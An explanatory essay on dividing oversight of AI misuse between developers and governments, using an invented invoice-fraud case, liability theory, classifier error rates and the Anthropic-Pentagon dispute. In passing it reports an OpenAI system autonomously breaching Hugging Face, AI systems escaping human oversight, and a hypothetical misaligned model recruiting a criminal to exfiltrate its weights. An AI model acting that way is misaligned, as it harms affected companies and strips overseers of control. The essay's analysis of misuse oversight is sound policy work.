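# Sharing oversight of AI misuse between developers and governments

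## What overseeing AI misuse involves and who can do it

People use AI systems to write scam messages, break into computer networks, make sexual images of others without consent and plan violence. Oversight of AI misuse means preventing such use, detecting it and dealing with the people responsible. The companies that build the systems currently do most of this work, largely under rules they wrote themselves. Governments get involved mainly when there is a crime to prosecute.

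Nobody knows how common misuse is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail but little systematic data on how often they happen or how much damage they do. The FBI's first partial count, for 2025, recorded 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams, with losses of $893 million (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). That count is probably low because it depends on victims complaining and recognizing that AI was involved. In one large case, US prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers (CBS News, *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*).

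### Misuse and unasked behavior

Misuse means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gives a similar but narrower definition, in which a human deliberately uses the system to cause harm "against the developer's wishes". The difference matters for who should oversee misuse, because under the narrower definition the developer's own rules determine what counts, and any use that the developer tolerates but the law forbids is left out.

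A model can also do harm that no user asked for. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will. In 2026 an OpenAI system, acting autonomously, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Police can look for the person who commits a fraud, but no such person was behind this breach, so the plaintiffs in a class action are suing OpenAI itself. They argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is not a sufficient defense, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

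Misuse and unasked behavior also need different remedies. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully helps against unasked behavior but does nothing against misuse, because a fraudster also wants a faithful assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that safeguards against misuse have to control who gets access and what help they can obtain. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people intend plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that don't raise it are possible in principle. They are writing about much more capable future systems, but the same tension already exists when someone asks a model to write a scam letter.

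The two kinds of harm can also occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own parameters somewhere outside the developer's control.

### Who the actors are

A developer is a company that trains a model and decides how to release it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available. A deployer is a business that builds a product on someone else's model and offers it to others. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, mention the language-learning company Duolingo, which built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user is the person who types the request. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops the model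 behind ChatGPT and sells the finished product.

On the government side, police and prosecutors pursue people who break the law, while regulators write and enforce rules for companies. Americans tend to treat these as the same job, but remarks by President Trump illustrate the difference. Duball reports that when Trump was asked about bad actors who use AI, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch them. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator that would look at the companies.

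### Seven tasks, followed through one case

Oversight involves seven tasks: writing the rules, detecting breaches, acting on accounts, telling the authorities, investigating and prosecuting, checking that the developer does its part, and compensating victims. An invented case illustrates all seven. Ray, who is short of money, pays for a month of a developer's chatbot. He has it pose as the lawyer of a real building-supply company and write a letter telling the company's customers that its bank details have changed, with his own account given as the new one. A roofing contractor believes the letter and sends $40,000.

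Criminal law and the developer's usage policy, which sets out what people may use its systems for, both forbid this. Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, under laws that long predate chatbots. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and lists phishing, extortion and falsified documents. In places, company rules go well beyond criminal law, as with OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty, and a company can rewrite them quickly. OpenAI announced its latest version on October 21, 2026, and put it into force 30 days later.

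Detection starts while Ray is still typing. His request passes through classifiers, automated programs that mark conversations as likely to break a rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers. Fast filters screen each request and answer, slower and more thorough programs recheck whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for what both missed. Ray's letter is hard to catch because companies do change banks and write to their customers about it, and nothing in the text shows whose account number it is. The contractor or his bank may well notice first. In one study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operating incidents, not crimes, so the figure is only a rough guide to misuse.

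Suppose a classifier does flag Ray, because by the third evening he is asking for the same letter in five different lawyers' names. The developer can then act on his account within minutes, without asking anyone. Anthropic lists its options as warning a user or throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. OpenAI lets users appeal. Real bans are similar. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned romance scammers and accounts whose operators posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). But a ban covers only the company's own service, so Ray can sign up with a competitor the same evening. He can also come back under a new name, which Anthropic specifically forbids.

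Then somebody has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Both companies commit in advance to reporting child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. Neither company's usage policy makes a similar commitment for fraud. In Ray's case, a police referral, in which a developer tells police about a user without having been asked, would be the developer's own choice. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways. A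 $40,000 fraud falls far outside that definition, so the developer may well close Ray's account without the police ever hearing of him.

If the contractor goes to the police himself, investigators instead start with the money and work back to the chatbot. They find a name on the bank account and want Ray's conversations. A federal statute, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (govinfo), requires a warrant to compel a provider of electronic communications to hand over recently stored messages. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) similarly requires a warrant for conversations, but only a subpoena for account details such as a name or payment record. The exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury does not cover invoice fraud. Speed still matters, because OpenAI warns that records may not survive without a preservation request. On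 request, it will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators ask again.

Such requests are still few but rising fast. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, its reported content requests rose to 146 and its requests for account details rose from 224 to 620. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025. It asks agencies to go directly to its business customers where possible, so if Ray had used a deployer's letter-writing app instead of the developer's chatbot, the warrant might go to the deployer.

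Prosecution is then ordinary criminal work, and the government does a lot of it. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026) reports more than 400 cases and over 800 defendants since early March, for scams of all kinds, with or without AI.

After a conviction establishes what Ray did, someone still needs to find out whether the developer ran the checks it had told the public about, how many similar cases it missed, and whether it could have stopped Ray on the first evening. This is the sixth task, and it requires someone with access to the company's records and no stake in the answers. That could be a regulator with powers of inspection, or an outside auditor of the kind that leading developers agreed to in a voluntary White House accord, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’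 AI development* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for how companies monitor and report incidents, which makes it hard to compare one developer's figures with another's.

Finally, a court can order Ray to repay the contractor's $40,000, but that helps only if Ray still has the money. Otherwise the contractor bears the loss or tries to recover it from someone who can pay, most obviously the developer. It is unclear whether the contractor would win. Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

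### What each side has that the other lacks

The developer's great advantage is that it can see the conversation before any letter goes out and can end Ray's access on a suspicion that no judge would accept as grounds for arrest. It also knows how its own model behaves, which outsiders find hard to learn. Trump gave that difficulty as a reason for leaving the companies to police themselves: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

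But the developer sees only the conversation, not the bank transfer, the victim, or the accounts Ray holds with its competitors. It may see less when a deployer runs the service that Ray uses, since, as Stein and colleagues point out, both deployers and their users often expect privacy from the company that runs the model. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer may see nothing. If Ray runs one on his own computer, no company can monitor or block his request for the letter, and the police have only what they can find on the computer and at the bank.

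The state can put those pieces together because it can compel evidence from the bank, the developer and the telephone company. It can also arrest and extradite people, which a developer cannot do. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that one of the three men in the $129 million case faces extradition from London. A law binds every firm in the country, including one that would rather save money on detection and take the customers its rivals ban. Voters can also remove the people who make the law, but they cannot remove a company's safety team, even though its decisions about whom to ban and whom to report to the police can greatly affect those people.

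The state's main limitation is that it usually cannot see misuse as it happens. It does not monitor users' conversations, and the warrant rule exists partly to prevent it from doing so. By the time investigators have grounds for a warrant, the contractor's money is usually gone.

### Three forms of regulation

Governments had to divide this kind of work with industry long before AI, and the terms for describing that division come from those earlier arrangements. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set out the standard distinctions in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008).

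Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules, and no public body formally oversees them. Ofcom gives the example of a 2004 code in which British mobile operators agreed to keep adult content away from children. Ofcom was describing an industry acting together under one code. AI usage policies are looser, since each developer writes its own.

Under co-regulation, the law sets aims and checks, companies work out and run the detailed controls, and a public authority can step in if they fail. For example, the law might require Ray's developer to have working fraud detection and let a regulator inspect it, but leave the design of the classifiers to the company. Under direct government control, which Ofcom calls statutory regulation, legislation or a regulator sets the specific requirements, and public authorities enforce them.

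Ofcom chooses among the three by looking at incentives. Self-regulation tends to work when the industry as a whole wants the problem solved, and tends to fail when an individual company gains by staying out or quietly ignoring the code. In later evidence, reprinted in the UK Parliament's Communications Committee report *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom added that co-regulation also struggles when commercial and public interests conflict strongly, though usually less than self-regulation does, because the authority backing it can impose a sanction. Ofcom thought direct regulation was usually the most effective where those interests clearly diverge.

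The United States now relies mostly on self-regulation. Duball describes its approach to the major developers as a "self-regulatory framework", and the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Incident-reporting laws in states such as California add a little co-regulation for the most serious dangers. The direct control that exists is criminal law, which applies to Ray but hardly at all to the company whose chatbot wrote his letters.

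## The arguments over who should carry the responsibility

The developer of the AI Ray used could have stopped his letter before it went out, and Ray had paid the company for a month's subscription, so it seems natural to hold it responsible. Responsibility can mean doing the work of preventing misuse or paying when prevention fails, and a party can carry one without the other. Developers now do most of the work of prevention, but nobody knows how much they would have to pay when it fails.

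### The case for developers

The economic form of the argument comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated it as "axiomatic" that accident law mainly exists to minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. On this view, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and the law should hold responsible the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, economists had previously asked only how best to compensate victims, but Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that liability also changes what people do beforehand. For example, a developer that expects to pay for fraud has a reason to look for it. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in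 Torts*, later used the idea to argue for a form of strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof that it was careless.

The developer may well not be the cheapest cost avoider in a single invoice fraud like Ray's. Ray could have prevented the fraud at no expense, but he wanted it to happen, and he may have no money to pay for it afterwards. The contractor could have called the supply company on a number he already had, and his bank could have compared the name on the account with the name on the invoice. The developer would have had to pick out one dishonest letter from many honest ones that look just like it. The developer's position is different if a user spends several evenings asking how to make a nerve agent. The future victims can do nothing to protect themselves and the police have never heard of the user, so the developer may be the only party able to act.

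Academic opinion leans toward placing responsibility on developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies concluding that developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus, subject to "a range of caveats". But that consensus is based on comparing developers with the users and operators of AI systems. The comparison makes sense for a faulty product, which the user also wants to avoid, but is less informative about fraud, where the product works and the user causes the harm.

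Posner's main complaint about Calabresi, that he condemned negligence liability without studying how it worked in practice, also applies here. Later research found that such liability does reduce accidents. Calabresi also claimed that making employers pay for workplace injuries had greatly reduced them. Posner replies that the effect is unclear, and that injuries may even have risen because workers took less care. AI misuse could likewise rise if banks and their customers took less care because they assumed developers would catch every fraud.

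Gatekeeper liability, another legal idea, fits misuse more closely because the wrongdoer is someone other than the party held liable. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have prevented. He defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. His examples of parties whom the law enlists as "de facto cops on the beat" include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. This liability usually supplements legal action against the wrongdoer, so making Ray's developer a gatekeeper would not excuse Ray.

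A developer looks like a gatekeeper because it can refuse a harmful request or close the user's account. How much that matters depends on whether the wrongdoer needs that particular gatekeeper. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor, but someone misusing a chatbot can do without any particular chatbot. The developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to refuse, when it decides whether to release the model.

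Making the developer pay can also be defended as fair, because the developer profits from the chatbot, while the contractor, who never used it, lost $40,000. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reviews two versions of this argument. In the first, people who impose far more risk on others than others impose on them should pay for the harm. In the second, manufacturers should pay because they can absorb a loss, or spread it across their customers, better than a victim can. Both are good reasons for making a developer pay, but not for letting it decide which users to ban or report to the police.

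Speed is a reason to leave some of those decisions with the developer, since no public authority could review Ray's request before the chatbot answered. But this argument applies only to blocking and banning. Checking whether a company's fraud detection works doesn't need to happen that fast, so an outsider can spend weeks on it.

### Why a developer left alone may do too little

Suppose a developer is choosing how closely to monitor its users. With no monitoring, it expects misuse to cause $100 million of harm a year. Basic monitoring costs $10 million and cuts the harm to $50 million. Strong monitoring costs $30 million and cuts it to $15 million. In this invented example, the company could sensibly choose a level of monitoring that is wrong for everyone else.

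| Monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to a firm that bears 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $100m | $30m |
| Basic | $10m | $50m | $60m | $25m |
| Strong | $30m | $15m | $45m | $34.5m |

Strong monitoring is best for society, at a total cost of $45 million. But most of the harm falls on people like the contractor. If the company bears only 30% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, its total cost is $25 million with basic monitoring and $34.5 million with strong monitoring, so it chooses basic.

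A firm that bears a share *s* of the harm pays 10 + 50*s* million dollars with basic monitoring and 30 + 15*s* million with strong monitoring. Strong monitoring is cheaper for the firm when 35*s* is greater than 20, so the firm must bear more than about 57% of the harm. If it bears less than 20%, having no monitoring is cheapest.

The state can close this gap by using liability to make the company bear more of the harm, requiring strong monitoring, or fining companies that stop at basic monitoring. For the company in the table, any fine above $9.5 million would be enough. In each case the company still runs the monitoring, and the state changes what the company gains or loses by doing it well.

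Competition widens the gap. Strong monitoring will block some honest customers by mistake and annoy others, and they may leave for a rival. If the company loses $5 million of profit this way, strong monitoring pays only if the company bears more than 71% of the harm. If it loses more than $15 million, strong monitoring doesn't pay even if it bears all of the harm. Society loses much less than the company does, because the rival gains the business. A rule that binds every firm removes much of this problem, because customers can't switch to a firm with laxer monitoring.

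David Evan Harris, who worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, told the US Senate that he had watched this happen. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) describes how Facebook chose in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took over that market, and Facebook and Instagram later introduced short viral videos to win it back. This is one anecdote from a campaigner for regulation, it concerns viral videos rather than misuse, and TikTok might have grown anyway. Harris also attached a more relevant *New York Times* article, which reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's top lawyer told the executives who reviewed the company's products for safety that AI approvals would now go through a fast-tracked "green lane".

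Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees. At the White House in September 2026, he said there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", as Duball reports. Companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model that same week over safety concerns. But the argument from competition is only that companies will stop short of extra care when it is expensive and mostly benefits strangers, which leaves room for them to be careful at other times.

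The value of one company's monitoring also depends on its rivals. If Ray is banned and finishes the letter on a competitor's chatbot, the company that banned him counts a prevented fraud, but the contractor still loses his money. In the worked example, strong monitoring prevents $35 million more harm than basic monitoring and costs $20 million more. If more than $15 million of that harm (about 43%) moves to other services, one company's strong monitoring is no longer worth the extra cost to society. It is worth more if the other companies do the same, or if someone can connect Ray's accounts across services. Companies could do some of this by sharing information, but a competitor that profits from lax rules has little reason to join in, and only a law can force it to.

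The $15 million margin also has to cover everything the table leaves out, including the privacy of innocent users, the time they spend appealing mistaken bans and the cost of government inspectors. Calabresi himself insisted on counting the cost of running the system. So the example doesn't support the idea that more monitoring is always better. No one has real figures to put in the table, either.

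### Who may decide what people can say

A developer that bans a user for fraud is at least enforcing a rule that legislators made. The parts of its usage policy that go further than the law have no such democratic backing, yet they let the developer decide, through its chatbot's refusals, what users can conveniently write, read about or argue for.

Making companies responsible by law can worsen this problem. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how private firms that have to police other businesses write inspection rights into their contracts and punish the violations they find. This gives regulators who are short of money a useful tool, but the study warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If a developer faces heavy penalties for missing a dangerous user but none for banning a harmless one, it will ban many harmless users.

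The state can't take over all the decisions about AI misuse, at least in the United States, where the First Amendment stops it from prohibiting most of the lawful speech that companies restrict. It can more easily give users some protection by regulating how companies decide, for example by requiring them to give a reason for a ban and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company. The legislature can also specify which harms it wants companies to look for, and so take the blame for that choice.

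### What companies, officials and campaigners want

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "the regulation of AI is essential", according to Pringle (2024) in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to 'oil companies'*. He supported internal and external testing before release, and some kind of licensing and registration for systems above a certain level of capability. Licensing would have let the government block a system before anyone could misuse it.

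OpenAI's position in September 2026 left much more to the companies. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the voluntary White House accord, which has no licensing requirement, although it says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time. On the day of the signing, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", sometimes by not training a model, and that it needed to be able to make confident safety cases. In that account, the company decides when to stop. Altman may still favor licensing, but a company can sign the accord and pace itself without a license.

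Other executives have moved between the two positions, or held both. Elon Musk once said that "having a referee is a good thing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a Senate forum in 2023 that the government is "ultimately responsible" for balancing innovation against safeguards. Both signed the accord, which Zuckerberg called a start rather than the only thing the companies would do.

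President Trump wants AI companies to oversee themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said after the signing, adding that the companies understand they have to do it. He also promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", but the Associated Press account doesn't describe any powers it would have.

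Connor Leahy, who cofounded the AI research group EleutherAI, takes nearly the opposite view. In 2024 he said that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions about what AI does to society as a whole. He compared them to oil companies, whose job is not to solve climate change, and said governments should stop oil companies from causing it or at least make them pay for the cleanup. The comparison works well for harm that no single company can control, but less well for Ray's case, because a developer may be able to read the user's plan, while an oil company doesn't know what a driver will do with a tank of gasoline. Leahy did hold AI companies responsible for what people can expect of their products, and he considered those products very unreliable.

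Many campaign groups want the government to set the standards. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organizations, among them Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for a law under which "the government, not AI companies" sets binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also want independent audits to be mandatory and states to stay free to go further than Congress.

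The letter is about advanced AI in general, and its main evidence is the incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped human oversight. Nobody had asked the systems to do this, so the letter only indirectly supports a larger state role in overseeing misuse. The signatories want co-regulation, with the companies still doing the daily work. They do not ask the government to read users' conversations or decide whom to ban. The president, too, expects the state to catch criminals. The two sides disagree mainly about who sets the companies' standards and whether anybody can enforce them.

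### Whether companies ask for rules to protect themselves

A company that asks for regulation may be trying to shed blame. Once a law lists the required precautions, the company can follow the list and treat any remaining harm as the legislature's fault. Some proposals would make that protection explicit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, proposes shielding participating developers from injury claims over users' misuse. But a law can set minimum precautions without saying that they are always enough, so that a developer that meets them but ignores an obvious danger can still be at fault.

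Regulation can also keep out competitors, because a startup could not afford a $30 million monitoring system that would be a small expense for the largest developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability would create new barriers to entry, but cites other scholars' view that the industry will tend toward natural monopoly anyway, so strict rules may serve consumers better than trying to preserve competition. That argument is not very convincing in 2026, when five competing developers signed the White House accord. A better answer is a threshold that exempts small companies whose models can do little damage, like the one in Altman's licensing proposal. However, fraudsters could still use models below the threshold, since a mediocre model is enough to write a fraudulent letter.

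Harris, who wants binding rules, is just as suspicious of companies' motives. He says that executives may want regulation but "often do not want *that* regulation", and that he has repeatedly seen lobbyists arrive at the last minute to change every "shall" in a bill to "may". His testimony also quotes IBM's chief executive as saying he would support regulation "as long as it is light touch". This is a good reason to read a bill's wording closely and find out who proposed each change, but not to reject regulation, since the worked example gives the same result whatever the company's motives are.

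### Whether the state would abuse its share

The other worry is that a government with power over AI developers will use that power for its own purposes. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made this a practical question. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

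The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Developers usually have the advantage of seeing conversations with their models, but Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. A monitoring program gave the prompts risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read.

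In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

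The courts have split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But the Pentagon had also labeled the company a risk under a different law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

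Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

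The Pentagon had a serious argument too. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and the objection that companies lack democratic authority applies at least as much when a company limits an elected government as when it limits a private user. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. But the Pentagon went much further than switching to another supplier, which it could have done.

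The government acted as a customer and used national security powers it already had, so keeping it out of misuse oversight would not have prevented any of this. But the dispute is relevant to which new powers to add. If Altman's licensing system had existed in February, an official who wanted the restrictions gone could also have threatened Anthropic's license. A narrower power, such as inspecting a company's fraud detection and publishing the results, would give that official much less to threaten with. Court review also helps, but not reliably, since the appeals court accepted the government's national security fears under the other law.

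## How developers detect and stop misuse

Companies control misuse in a series of steps. Software handles nearly all cases and passes the few others to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes these steps for violence, and Anthropic and Google describe many of the same steps for fraud and hacking.

### From the usage policy to the ban

The usage policy comes first because it determines what misuse everyone else looks for. OpenAI then trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence. A refusal can be partial, so a student who asks about a historical bombing should get an account of what happened without the working details of the bomb.

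Refusing a request takes no staff time and does little harm to an innocent user. But the user can keep asking, and the model may have only a few lines of text to judge from. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless by itself while a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations suggests something worse.

The company therefore also runs automated systems that look at users' behavior as well as their words. Some are simple, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal images. Others include classifiers and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and so can take more context into account.

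Some of these tools are much more reliable than others. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018. A hash match is close to proof because someone has already identified the image. There is no previously identified copy to match against for a planned shooting or Ray's letter, so for most misuse the developer has to rely on classifiers and accept that some flags will be wrong.

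Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, what came before it, and any relevant history. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke a rule, or pass the case on for closer investigation. If OpenAI bans the user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Linked accounts matter most when the user belongs to an organized group, and the large developers have special teams for such cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators establish what a group was doing, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Some of their leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acted on an outside lead when it began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp.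 It later passed further signs of the operation to other companies and the authorities.

Developers resolve most misuse cases directly with the user, but OpenAI tells the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about almost everyone it flags if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the user count, which is about right for the largest chatbots. A classifier that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,188 planners and about 1.2 million other people.

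It finds about 1,190 planners and misses 12. But it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining users, or about 1.2 million people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

The developer can set the classifier to flag only the most alarming conversations. Suppose it then catches 80% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000.

| Setting | Planners found | Planners missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
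|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,188 | 12 | about 1.2 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Strict | 960 | 240 | about 12,000 | about 1 in 14 |

The strict setting spares nearly 1.2 million innocent people but misses another 228 planners. No calculation can determine whether that is a good trade, and each developer currently decides for itself.

In general, if a fraction *p* of users are planners, the classifier catches a fraction *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are right is

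*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, half the flags are correct only if *f* is about as small as *pc*. In the example, the false-flag rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

Common kinds of misuse are much easier to detect. If one user in a thousand were writing fraudulent letters, the sensitive classifier would catch about 1.19 million of them and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other users, so about half its flags would be correct. Software that is nearly useless by itself against mass violence could therefore still be useful against fraud. This assumes that it is equally accurate at detecting both, which is optimistic because Ray's letter looks so much like an honest one.

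The number of mistakes a developer can tolerate therefore depends on what it does with a flag. If the chatbot only declines one request, a thousand mistakes for each planner may be tolerable. Banning all those people would not be, and sending their names to the police would make the few real cases harder to find.

### What human review can repair

Reviewers can remove most of the false flags, but this takes a lot of labor. If each of the 1.2 million weekly flags takes five minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. If these reviewers recognized 99% of the planners and cleared 99% of the innocent people, they would pass on about 1,180 planners and 12,000 innocent people, so about one in eleven would be a planner. A second set of equally good reviewers would leave about 1,160 planners and 120 innocent people, if their mistakes were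 independent of the first set's.

That last condition is unrealistic. Both sets of reviewers read the same words, so if a novelist and someone planning violence have typed much the same thing, a second reviewer will probably make the same mistake as the first. Telling them apart requires facts from outside the conversation, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone, which the developer usually doesn't have.

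Human review does not catch people planning harm if the classifier missed them or if they never mention their plans to a chatbot. It also means that strangers read the private conversations of many innocent people, although OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

Real review teams may be far too small to check flagged conversations in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. A developer with few reviewers has to choose a stricter setting or leave flags waiting, and a flag reviewed after a week may be useless if the user plans to act sooner.

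Even when the classifier and the reviewers correctly identify misuse, someone still has to decide what to do beyond banning the account. OpenAI faced this decision after it banned the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

### Holding a model back

As models become more capable, every case of misuse that a developer misses becomes more dangerous. The developer can respond by building better classifiers, not releasing the model, or making its existing classifiers more sensitive, which produces more false flags. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

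In the same essay, published in November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He called the delays costly.

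Like OpenAI's halted rollout in September, Anthropic's pause cost the company sales for the sake of safety. By pausing, Anthropic also admitted that its misuse controls were too weak. But Anthropic chose the standard, measured its own classifiers against it and will decide when they pass. A rival with worse classifiers and a lower standard could release its model on time, and its customers could not easily tell that its controls were weaker.

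### What the published numbers show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, a figure it reported in January (Anthropic, 2026). The eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a few people opening accounts in bulk. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. It also bans accounts for breaching its commercial terms or its rules on which countries may use Claude, so many of the banned accounts may not have been used to harm anyone.

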